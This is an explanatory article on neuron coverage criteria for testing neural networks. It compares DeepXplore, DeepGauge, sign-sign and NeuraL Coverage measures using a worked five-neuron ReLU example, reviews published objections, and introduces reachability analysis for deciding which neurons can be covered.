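# Neuron coverage for testing neural networks and its computation by reachability analysis

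## Code coverage, neural networks and the idea of neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network a set of tests has exercised. A neuron is a unit in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the network's input and its output, and it outputs a single number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *DeepXplore* as a counterpart to code coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests have run. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 89 papers, the earliest from 2017, that use some form of coverage to judge, generate or select tests for deep learning models.

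Reachability analysis carries a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer, whereas a test runs a single input. It can therefore show which neurons some input in the region activates and which neurons no input in the region can activate. Testing leaves open whether a neuron that stayed inactive could be activated by an input that was not tested.

### Test suites and statement coverage

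A test case is an input used to check a program's result, and a test suite is a set of test cases. Almost no program has few enough inputs to try them all, so testers need a criterion for when they have tested enough. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart called this the central question of software testing. They wanted a criterion that guaranteed a program had no errors left if it passed a suite that met the criterion. As Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has the properties needed for this, and they turned to practical ones instead.

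Many practical test adequacy criteria are coverage criteria. A coverage criterion lists the items that a test suite must exercise and defines what counts as exercising each one. A suite that exercises them all is adequate by that criterion, but not necessarily by others. Testers can use the criterion as a stopping rule, adding tests until the suite is adequate, or as a measurement of the share of items exercised so far, from 0 to 1. They can also turn any such measurement into a stopping rule by setting a minimum score.

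Statement coverage is about the weakest of these criteria:

statement coverage = (statements that at least one test executes) / (all statements in the program)

The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) computes statement coverage for an 18-statement C function that decodes text from web forms. The function turns each plus sign into a space, and each percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits into the character with that code. A suite of three well-formed strings, one of them `test+case%1Dadequacy`, executes 17 of the 18 statements, for a coverage of 0.94. It misses the statement that sets an error flag when a digit is invalid. A suite with only the string `adequate+test%0Dexecution%7U` executes all 18, because U is not a hexadecimal digit.

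The reason for the criterion is that testing can reveal a fault in a statement only by executing that statement. But executing it may not be enough. If the programmer typed 6 instead of 16 in the line that computes 16 × (first digit) + (second digit), the faulty line would still produce the right character whenever the first digit is 0, as in `%0D`. Zhu and colleagues concede that when they wrote, it was still unclear exactly how a given criterion relates to the correctness of the software that passes.

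Full statement coverage is also sometimes impossible because programs contain dead code, statements that no input can reach. Dead code often exists for innocent reasons, such as checks for errors that never occur. Whether a given statement is dead is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Some teams therefore set a goal below 100%, which is easy but rather arbitrary. Others, under certain avionics standards, write a justification for each item their tests left uncovered.

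### A feed-forward ReLU network

In a feed-forward network, numbers move in one direction, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the neuron's output. One of the most popular is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If v1, v2 and so on are the outputs of the previous layer, a ReLU neuron computes

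u = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + b (pre-activation)

v = ReLU(u) = max(0, u) (output)

Training sets the weights w and the bias b. Afterwards they stay fixed.

A ReLU neuron is on for an input when its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. (Conventions differ at exactly zero, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) counts zero as on.) The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU either always passes on its pre-activation unchanged or always outputs zero, so the hidden layers together compute a single linear function plus a constant. In this respect, an activation pattern is like one execution path through a program, except that no branch in the source code corresponds to it.

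The code for such a network is short. It multiplies the input by a matrix, adds the biases, takes the maximum with zero, and repeats these steps for the next layer. The underlying software contains branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. Very different inputs therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches. One test can bring statement coverage to 100%, even if the weights are random numbers, because statement coverage takes no account of the weights, which contain everything the network has learned.

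### DeepXplore and the definition of neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues put neurons in the place of statements. Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold. Then

NC(T) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for at least one". That is evidently a slip, since the experiments count a neuron as covered once a single input activates it. Huang and colleagues, who use the "at least one" reading, describe neuron coverage as the variant of statement coverage for neural networks.

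A neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later layers, so a test that leaves it at zero gives no evidence about what happens when it contributes, just as a test that skips a line of code gives no evidence about what that line does. Pei and colleagues also drew on earlier findings that each neuron tends to detect a distinct feature, and they treated activated neurons as a sign of which learned rules an input had exercised. In their example, a classifier separates faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for red things. If it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary testing will probably never reveal the error, because clowns are rare in test sets. They hoped that a test suite with high neuron coverage would have exercised many of the learned rules and would therefore be more likely to find such corner cases.

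The clown example also shows a weakness of neuron coverage, though. A picture of a pale nose and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons, so a test suite could reach full coverage without including a red nose. Researchers have since proposed many other criteria, some of which count combinations of neurons. Most are still based on the structure of the network, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

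To compare neuron coverage with code coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of 15 networks, built for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection. Line coverage was 100% for every network, while neuron coverage was at most 34%. Neuron coverage was between 25.7% and 33.1% on the three digit classifiers, and between 0.3% and 1.5% on three much larger classifiers of general images. These figures are for a threshold of 0.75, with outputs rescaled where necessary to lie between 0 and 1.

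That is good evidence against line coverage. It is weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because a measure can be hard to maximize without being informative, and because neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of zero, 25 random images can bring the neuron coverage of a digit classifier close to 100%, according to work by Sun and colleagues that Odena and Goodfellow cite.

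Another *DeepXplore* experiment bears more directly on the idea of learned rules. It used 200 pairs of digit images and a network with 268 neurons, of which an average image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared only 45.9, so the set of active neurons does depend on what the image shows. This result does not show that activating more neurons makes a test suite better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) remark in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that researchers in the field had implicitly assumed that it does.

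DeepXplore itself is a tool for generating tests, and coverage is only part of what it maximises. A user supplies several networks trained for the same task, along with unlabelled inputs on which they agree. Starting from one such input, which all the networks place in some class c, the tool changes the input in small steps so as to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 × (one chosen network's score for c) + λ2 × (output of one neuron that is still inactive)

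At each step it follows the gradient, the direction in which this quantity rises fastest. The terms with the class scores push the chosen network to disagree with the others, which indicates a likely error without the need for a labelled input. The last term raises coverage, and the constants λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms.

Pei and colleagues measured the effect of the coverage term by switching it off and on in three runs on digit images. With the term on, neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point. The generated images differed more from their starting images, and the number of disagreements fell. In one run, the average sum of pixel differences rose from 237.9 to 283.3, and disagreements fell from 871 to 776. They took this to mean that the failures were more diverse, with fewer repeats. That may be right, but distance from the starting image is a crude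 proxy for diversity, and they did not count distinct causes of failure.

### An example network with two tests

We can work through a small network by hand to see what a coverage figure does not determine. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and five neurons in two hidden layers.

Layer 1: n1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and n2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Layer 2: n3 = ReLU(n1 − n2), n4 = ReLU(n1 + n2 − 2.5) and n5 = ReLU(n1 + n2 − 3.2)

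Every weight is 1 or −1, and only n4 and n5 have nonzero biases. The example omits the usual output layer because it doesn't affect the coverage of the hidden neurons. The suite has two tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the threshold is 0.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | On test (0, 1) | On test (0, −1) | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | x1 + x2 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| n2 | x1 − x2 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| n3 | n1 − n2 | 1 | −1 | yes |
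| n4 | n1 + n2 − 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | no |
| n5 | n1 + n2 − 3.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | no |

The test (0, 1) activates n1 and n3, and (0, −1) activates n2. Neuron coverage is therefore 3/5. (No test has n1 and n2 on together, just as no picture in the earlier suite had a red nose.)

Two tests are too few to conclude that n4 and n5 can never be activated. Other inputs bring n4 closer to activation. At the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum n1 + n2 is 2, which raises the pre-activation of n4 from −1.5 to −0.5. A tester might therefore keep searching, but the square of permitted inputs contains infinitely many points. One test can prove that a neuron can be activated, but it can't be proved unreachable by any number of failed tests. Dijkstra made the same point about program testing, which can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

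If some input activates n4 or n5, coverage of 3/5 means the suite has a gap and needs more tests. If no input does, as the section on exact propagation with star sets proves, the suite has already covered every neuron it could, and further searching cannot raise the figure. The same uncertainty arises in real networks. When Pei and colleagues timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks, saying that some neurons there were very hard to activate. They did not establish whether any of them were impossible to activate.

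A computer can always answer this question for a ReLU network when the inputs come from a region such as this square, though not always for a program in general. Five neurons allow at most 2⁵ = 32 activation patterns, and the network is linear within each one, so a computer can check them one by one. With thousands of neurons, the number of conceivable patterns is astronomical, and the difficulty becomes the amount of computation required.

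Such a computation works with sets instead of single tests. An input set is a region of inputs, such as the square −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. The reachable set of a layer contains all the values the layer can take on inputs from that region. If f(x) is the layer's output on input x and X is the input set, the reachable set is { f(x) : x in X }. The idea comes from software checking, where, as *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) explains, engineers ask whether a system can get from given starting states into a particular state. Verification tools such as *NNV* (2020) compute reachable sets one layer at a time, using the set for each layer as the input set of the next. In the example, n4 is within reach if and only if the reachable set of layer 1 contains a pair (n1, n2) whose sum exceeds 2.5. For n5, the sum must exceed 3.2.

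## What the main coverage criteria count

Neuron coverage (NC) has one item to cover per neuron. Later criteria count other things, such as ranges of a neuron's output, the most active neurons in a layer, or changes that pass from one neuron to another. The examples below reuse the five-neuron network and its two tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Some add a third test, (1, −0.5), which gives n1 to n5 pre-activations of 0.5, 1.5, −1, −0.5 and −1.2. The third test leaves NC at 3/5, although it is the first to turn on n1 and n2 together.

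### The threshold and the scale of the outputs

Raising the threshold lowers NC by different amounts in different networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the main criteria for several networks, measured with their standard test sets. For LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, NC was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 30.95% at 0.5 and 23.81% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger image classifier, NC was 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

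With any threshold above zero, NC also depends on the scale of each neuron's outputs, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the weights and bias of n1 by 10 and divide by 10 the weights that later neurons apply to n1's output. The network computes the same function, because ReLU(10u) = 10 × ReLU(u). But a test that made n1 output 0.1 now makes it output 1, which is above a threshold of 0.75.

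One response is to rescale the outputs within each layer, separately for each test:

scaled output = (output − smallest output in the layer) / (largest output in the layer − smallest output in the layer)

This scaling cancels a factor common to the whole layer, but not one that affects a single neuron. Unless all the outputs in a layer are equal, it also always gives one neuron the value 1 and another the value 0, however weak or strong the response was. On the input (0.2, 0.1), n1 and n2 output 0.3 and 0.1. Scaling turns these into 1 and 0, so n1 passes a threshold of 0.75 with a raw output of only 0.3. On (1, 0.5), the outputs are 1.5 and 0.5, which also become 1 and 0, so n2 fails a threshold of 0.25 that its raw output would have passed. Scaled NC is therefore closer to a measure of rank within the layer, and its figures aren't comparable with unscaled ones.

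### Ranges of a single neuron's output

NC counts a neuron as covered whether its output is just above the threshold or far above it. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed three finer criteria. For each neuron n, low(n) and high(n) are the lowest and highest outputs recorded when the training data is run through the network. *DeepGauge* treats outputs within this range as the neuron's main behaviour and outputs outside it as corner cases.

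k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests hit:

KMNC = (sections that contain the output of at least one test, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) count outputs beyond the range:

NBC = (neurons that exceed high(n) on some test + neurons that fall below low(n) on some test) / (2 × |N|)

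SNAC = (neurons that exceed high(n) on some test) / |N|

For the example network, suppose the training set has two inputs, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The outputs of n1, n2 and n3 then range from 0 to 1, while n4 and n5 output 0 both times. The KMNC count here leaves out n4 and n5 because their ranges have zero width; a tool needs some rule for such neurons. With k = 5, the tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) hit the first and last sections of n1, n2 and n3, so KMNC is 6/15, or 0.4. No output exceeds 1, so NBC and SNAC are both zero. The third test puts n1 at 0.5, in a new section, and n2 at 1.5, above its range. KMNC rises to 7/15, NBC to 1/10 and SNAC to 1/5.

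The rescaling trick doesn't affect any of the three criteria, because it scales a neuron's range by the same factor as its outputs. The criteria do depend on the training data. Adding more data can only widen the ranges, which makes the corner cases harder to reach. In a ReLU network, half of the NBC items may be impossible to cover, because a neuron that output 0 on some training input has a minimum of 0 and can never go below it.

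A test hits at most one of a neuron's k sections, so a suite of |S| tests can reach a KMNC of at most |S|/k. At their highest k, 10,000, Ma and colleagues measured KMNC between 37.2% and 39.7% on three digit classifiers, using 10,000 images. On two large image classifiers, using 5,000 images, they measured 13.5% and 22.8%. They attributed the lower coverage on the large networks partly to size and complexity, while noting that the larger of the two had the higher score. But the smaller test suite also lowered the highest possible score from 100% to 50%.

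Published values of these criteria can differ widely. For LeNet-1 on the standard digit tests, Ma and colleagues report a SNAC of 38.5%, and Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. The gap could come from different trained weights or different rules about which layers count. A SNAC figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the exact network and tool that produced it.

### The most active neurons in a layer

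Ma and colleagues also defined two criteria that compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC = (neurons in the top k of their layer on some test) / |N|

With k = 1, the most active neurons on (0, 1) are n1 in layer 1 and n3 in layer 2. On (0, −1), n2 is the most active in layer 1, but all three neurons in layer 2 output 0. If ties go to the lowest-numbered neuron, n3 is chosen again and TKNC is 3/5. Under a different tie rule, n4 could count as covered even though its output was never positive.

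Increasing k never lowers TKNC, and once k reaches the size of the widest layer, a single test covers every neuron. But Usman and colleagues report 88.57% for k = 10 and 1.0% for k = 1,000 on LeNet-1, so the 1.0% figure can't be TKNC as Ma and colleagues define it.

A top-k neuron pattern (TKNP) records which k neurons had the highest outputs in each layer for a single test. With the same rule for ties, (0, 1) has the pattern ({n1}, {n3}) and (0, −1) has ({n2}, {n3}), so the count is 2. Ma and colleagues report the number of distinct patterns, not a share. On LeNet-1 with k = 1, 10,000 digit images produced only 76 patterns. On both large image classifiers, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns whether k was 1, 2 or 3, so the measure was little more than a count of the tests.

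### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

None of these criteria considers whether one neuron affects another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, took that idea from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed and that guidance for avionics software prescribes for the most critical applications. MC/DC applies to decisions made up of several conditions, such as

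((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

Each condition must be true on some test and false on another, and the tests must show that changing each condition alone can change the decision. For the condition a > 3, two tests with b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4 are enough, one with a > 3 and one with a ≤ 3. The decision is true on the first test and false on the second, and only the condition a > 3 has changed.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones. Their criteria count pairs (a, b), with a in one layer and b in the next, and covering a pair takes two tests. Between the tests, each neuron in the pair must either switch between on and off, or stay on or off while its value changes by more than a chosen amount. These two options for each neuron give four criteria, all of which require that the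 other neurons in a's layer not switch.

| Criterion | Neuron a | Neuron b | Example tests | Pair covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches | switches | (0, 1) and (1, −0.5) | (n2, n3) |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes in value only | switches | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | (n1, n3) |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches | changes in value only | (0, 1) and (1, −0.5) | (n2, n4) |
| Value-value (VV) | changes in value only | changes in value only | (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.6) | (n1, n3) |

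For each criterion,

coverage = (pairs that some two tests in the suite cover) / (all pairs)

In the SS example, n1 and n3 are on and n2 is off for the input (0, 1). For (1, −0.5), n1 and n2 are on and n3 is off. Only n2 switches in layer 1, and n3 also switches, so the tests cover the pair (n2, n3). This is one of the 2 × 3 = 6 pairs between the hidden layers, so SS coverage is 1/6. The original tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1), cover no pairs because n1 and n2 both switch between them.

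Sun and colleagues describe SS coverage as evidence that a independently affects b. The evidence is weaker than in the Boolean case, where the other conditions stay exactly the same. Here the other neurons stay on or off as before, but their values may change, and those changes could switch b. In the example, n1 falls from 1 to 0.5, but n2 is still decisive, because n3 would have stayed on at 0.5 if n2 had stayed at 0. SS coverage does not require checking this.

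In the SV example, the pre-activation of n4 goes from −1.5 to −0.5, a factor of three. Sun and colleagues required a factor of two in their experiments, so the pair (n2, n4) counts as covered, even though n4 outputs 0 on both tests and passes no change to the next layer.

Sun and colleagues prove that full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage. Covering a pair (a, b) requires b to be on for one of the two tests, so a suite that covers every pair turns on every such b. (Their definition counts a pre-activation of exactly 0 as on, whereas NC with a threshold of 0 doesn't.) The result helps little if some neuron can never be on, because then neither criterion can reach 100%. In the example, four of the six pairs end in n4 or n5.

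SS coverage is also hard to raise with ordinary tests. Usman and colleagues measured it on five networks using standard test sets and found values between 5.77% and 44.17%. They used groups of neurons instead of single neurons to keep the computation manageable. Sun and colleagues generated tests specifically to cover pairs and reached between 86.7% and 100% on ten small digit classifiers.

### Combinations, paths and causal links

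In the clown example, no test activated both neurons at once. Combinatorial coverage addresses this gap, at least when the neurons are in the same layer. For every group of t neurons in a layer, it lists all 2^t combinations of on and off. With t = 2, the example network has one pair in layer 1 and three in layer 2, which makes 16 combinations to cover. The two original tests cover 7 of them. The third test adds an eighth, in which n1 and n2 are both on.

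Path coverage similarly counts combinations of neuron states, but across layers. A path is a sequence of neurons from consecutive layers, and in the fullest version, each on/off combination along each path is an item. The example network has 6 paths of length two and therefore 24 items, and the two original tests cover 12 of them. Guo and colleagues describe some later path criteria that include only neurons that an attribution method marks as important to the network's decision. Such a method traces an output back to the neurons that contributed to it.

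Causality-aware coverage, introduced in 2023, is the share of connections between neurons in adjacent layers that a statistical test recovers. For each connection from a to b, the method reduces the influence of the other neurons that feed b, then tests whether a and b are still dependent across the suite. Two inputs are too few for such a test, so the example network has no meaningful value.

### The cost of measuring coverage on a test suite

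Every criterion requires running all the tests through the network. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated how much time each criterion adds to that. For NC, the added time is Θ(s·m), where s is the number of tests and m is the number of neurons. Θ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in parentheses. The table omits the Θ and also uses r for the number of training inputs and w for the number of neurons in a layer.

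| Criterion | Time in addition to running the tests |
|---|---|
| NC | s·m |
| SNAC, NBC | s·m + r·m |
| KMNC | s·k·m + r·m |
| TKNC, TKNP | s × (sum of w·log w over the layers) |
| NLC (next subsection) | s × (sum of w² over the layers) |
| Causality-aware | s × (sum of w² over the chosen layers), plus the independence tests |
| Sign-sign | s²·m² |
| Combinatorial, groups of t | s·t × (number of groups of t neurons) |
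| Paths of length k | s·k × (number of paths) |

A program can avoid the factor of k for KMNC by calculating directly which section an output falls into instead of checking every section. The factor of s² for sign-sign coverage is more serious, since 10,000 tests make almost 50 million pairs.

Ren and colleagues class the combinatorial and path criteria as exponential, and left them out of their experiments on language models for that reason. The growth is exponential in the group size t or the path length. If t stays at 2, the number of combinations grows only with the square of the layer's width. Even so, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and it has about 166 million groups of three and about 41 billion groups of four. Four such layers in a row contain 10¹² paths.

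Implementation also affects the running time. The paper that introduced NLC reports that testing tools spent more than 80% of their time calculating coverage, mostly in slow loops. Rewriting the existing criteria as matrix operations made the calculation over 100 times faster.

### NeuraL Coverage

All the criteria that count on/off states, sections or ranks cut a continuous output into discrete pieces. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023, reject that approach. They argue that a neuron is not an independent unit like a program statement, because the neurons in a layer process features jointly and their outputs are correlated. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

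1. It describes the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It considers the density of that distribution, so that rare outputs differ from common ones.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It can run as matrix operations.
7. It is cheap to update when a new test arrives.
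8. It has no settings for the user to choose, such as a threshold or k.

The paper that proposes NeuraL Coverage (NLC) concludes that NLC satisfies all eight requirements and that none of the twelve earlier criteria it compares does. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people wrote the requirements and the criterion.

NLC measures how widely the outputs of each layer spread over a test suite. For one neuron, the spread is the variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons a and b, the covariance is

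cov(a, b) = average of (output of a − mean of a) × (output of b − mean of b)

which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with w neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1/w²) × (sum of |cov(a, b)| over all ordered pairs of neurons in the layer)

and the NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

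On the tests (0, 1) and (0, −1), n1 outputs 1 and 0 while n2 outputs 0 and 1. Each has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. Layer 1 therefore contributes (4 × 0.25)/4 = 0.25. In layer 2 only n3 varies, and it contributes 0.25/9 ≈ 0.028, so the total is about 0.278.

### Objections to NLC

Adding the third test, (1, −0.5), lowers this total to about 0.247. The test turns on n1 and n2 together for the first time, takes n2 beyond its training range and covers the first sign-sign pair. But it places n1 at its mean and repeats an output of n3, so the average spread shrinks.

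Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, first object that adding tests can lower the variance of a neuron's output. In their example, a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The larger suite contains both original tests, so it can't have exercised less of the network. They regard monotonicity, the property that adding tests never lowers coverage, as fundamental to any coverage criterion.

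Yuan and colleagues note that variance can fall, so they update the value only when a new input raises it and discard the input otherwise. Kim and colleagues object that the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance reaches 100 and the tool discards the other two, so the first order gives a value 37.5% lower for the same four tests.

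To measure this effect in practice, they shuffled the standard test sets of two image collections 20 times and calculated NLC for three networks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These gaps are small compared with the one in the invented example, but they could easily hide or reverse a small difference between two test suites. Ren and colleagues also note that the variant that discards inputs is sensitive to their order.

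NLC also has no upper limit, so nobody can express it as a percentage or say in advance what value would be enough. Yuan and colleagues suggest treating a plateau in the value as a sign that the tests have covered nearly all of the network's behaviours. But the value may equally have stopped rising because the new tests resemble the old ones. According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan's group also argued that coverage of neural networks isn't comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should make NLC as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that goal for a tool that generates tests, but say it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop.

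Adding up absolute covariances discards the structure of the correlations. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices with the same sum for three neurons, although in one the neurons correlate in a chain and in the other only the first and third correlate. They suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second, but concede that this would not fix the other faults. It would also add a fault, because the determinant is zero whenever a neuron in the layer never varies, as with n4 and n5 on all three tests, or whenever there are no more tests than neurons.

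Adding up the layers creates a different problem, because layers with large outputs dominate the total. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer accounted for over 89% of it. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Their remaining objection is to the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had no independent measure of a test suite's quality, so they built three suites whose order of diversity they considered obvious. They ranked the original test set first, then a set ten times as large made by adding random noise to only 100 of the test images, then a set of the original size made the same way. For a text model, they shuffled the words of 100 sentences instead of adding noise. A good criterion should score the three suites in that order. On the text model, NLC did so, gaining 1,279.81, 132.99 and 11.01 over its value on the training data. NC at a threshold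 of 0.5 gained 0.015, 0.027 and 0.018 percentage points, which put the larger shuffled set first and the original test set last.

Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how one measures it, and that a network can respond quite differently to noisy copies that look alike to people. They compared the distribution of neuron outputs for sets of noisy images with that for the full CIFAR-10 test set. A set made from 100 random images was very close to the full set, while one made from 100 similar images was about 200 times further away. This shows that noisy copies need not be much less diverse, but not that they are as diverse as 10,000 different photographs. The order that Yuan and colleagues assumed still seems plausible for most purposes.

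Yuan and colleagues also assumed that the original tests were better at finding faults than a smaller set of images altered with adversarial methods, which search for changes likely to mislead the network. The alterations they used had not changed the network's predictions. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a training setup. The original tests exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumed order isn't guaranteed. Kim and colleagues did not criticize the design of a separate experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide test generation.

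Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The objections about monotonicity, test order and the missing upper limit follow from the formulas, so new experiments could not refute them, but the dispute about diversity is less settled.

### Which criteria give a percentage and a stopping rule

A coverage percentage requires a finite list of items, fixed before testing starts. If one test or one pair of tests is enough to cover each item, regardless of the rest of the suite, then adding tests can't lower the percentage and the order of the tests doesn't matter.

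| Criterion | Finite list of items | Never falls as tests are added | Independent of test order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC | yes | yes | yes |
| SS, VS, SV, VV | yes | yes | yes |
| Combinatorial and path coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| TKNP | yes, but usually reported as a count | yes | yes |
| Causality-aware coverage | yes | not guaranteed | yes |
| NLC, plain formula | no | no | yes |
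| NLC, discarding inputs | no | only within one run | no |

For KMNC, NBC and SNAC, this holds only if the ranges from the training data stay fixed. It may not hold for causality-aware coverage, because a statistical test that detects a dependence in a small suite may not detect it in a larger one.

Kim and colleagues write that no other criterion they examined has the same shortcoming as NLC, but cluster coverage, the measure in TensorFuzz, has a similar one. Its count can depend on the order of the tests, because it adds a cluster only when a layer's outputs are further than a set distance from all those already stored. Suppose the distance is 1 and three tests give a single neuron the outputs 0, 0.6 and 1.2. In that order there are two clusters, but if 0.6 comes first there is only one.

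An unbounded measure can be converted into one with a finite list of items to cover. Surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test's neuron outputs lie from those of the training data, also has no upper limit. Its inventors set lower and upper bounds, divided the range into buckets and counted the buckets that the tests reached. Doing the same for NLC on individual tests would mean giving up the first and last of its eight requirements, because buckets are discrete and someone has to choose them. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure, perhaps the volume the outputs fill, could be monotone and independent of test order without such choices.

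Even a criterion with a finite list gives a usable stopping rule only if testers know which items are possible to cover.

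## What it means for an input set to cover a neuron

Which items are possible to cover depends on which inputs the testers allow. Let X be an input set, such as a box, that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Each neuron then has a smallest and a largest output over X. For a threshold t, a neuron is

- coverable if its largest output over X is above t, so that at least one input in X activates it;
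- always covered if its smallest output over X is above t, so that every input in X activates it;
- uncoverable if its largest output over X is t or less, so that no input in X activates it.

Every always-covered neuron is therefore also coverable. We explain how to compute these outputs for real networks in later sections, but we can compute them by hand for the five-neuron example.

### "Some input" and "every input"

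The definition by Pei and colleagues applies to single inputs. If the test is a whole set of inputs, there are two natural ways to extend it:

NC-some(X) = (neurons whose largest output over X is above t) / |N|

NC-every(X) = (neurons whose smallest output over X is above t) / |N|

NC-some treats X as a pool from which to draw tests, and it is the highest neuron coverage that any suite drawn from X can reach. NC-every treats X as one big test and counts only the neurons that are active whichever input in X occurs. For any non-empty test suite T drawn from X,

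NC-every(X) ≤ NC(T) ≤ NC-some(X)

because each test activates all the always covered neurons and none of the uncoverable ones.

With a threshold of 0, both n1 and n2 are on throughout the box where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, so the formulas for layer 2 simplify.

| Neuron | Pre-activation in the box | Smallest | Largest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | x1 + x2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | always covered |
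| n2 | x1 − x2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | always covered |
| n3 | n1 − n2 = 2·x2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | coverable |
| n4 | n1 + n2 − 2.5 = 2·x1 − 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | uncoverable |
| n5 | n1 + n2 − 3.2 = 2·x1 − 3.2 | −2.2 | −1.2 | uncoverable |

For the box, NC-some is 3/5 and NC-every is 2/5. The box has an area of 0.25, which is 6.25% of the full square from −1 to 1. NC-some is also 3/5 for the full square, because n4 and n5 stay off across all of it, as proved in the section on exact propagation. NC-every is 0 for the full square, because the input (−1, 0) activates no neurons. In general, enlarging X can never lower NC-some or raise NC-every.

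NC-every also depends on how testers divide the inputs. Suppose a suite consists of several sets, and a neuron counts as covered if at least one set always activates it. If we cut the box in two at x2 = 0.05, the pre-activation of n3 is at least 0.1 throughout the upper part, so every input there activates n3. Coverage rises from 2/5 to 3/5, although the two parts together contain the same inputs as the original box. An NC-every figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets.

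### Both readings on aircraft networks

The two readings can differ greatly on real networks. The neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) looked for neurons that always output zero, because deleting them makes a network smaller without changing what it computes. They ran 20,000 random inputs through each network, and 1,069 of the 13,500 neurons never activated. For each of these, they gave a solver up to four hours to find an input that raised the output to at least 0.01. The solver proved that 535 could not reach this value, found activating inputs for 15 and ran out of time on 519.

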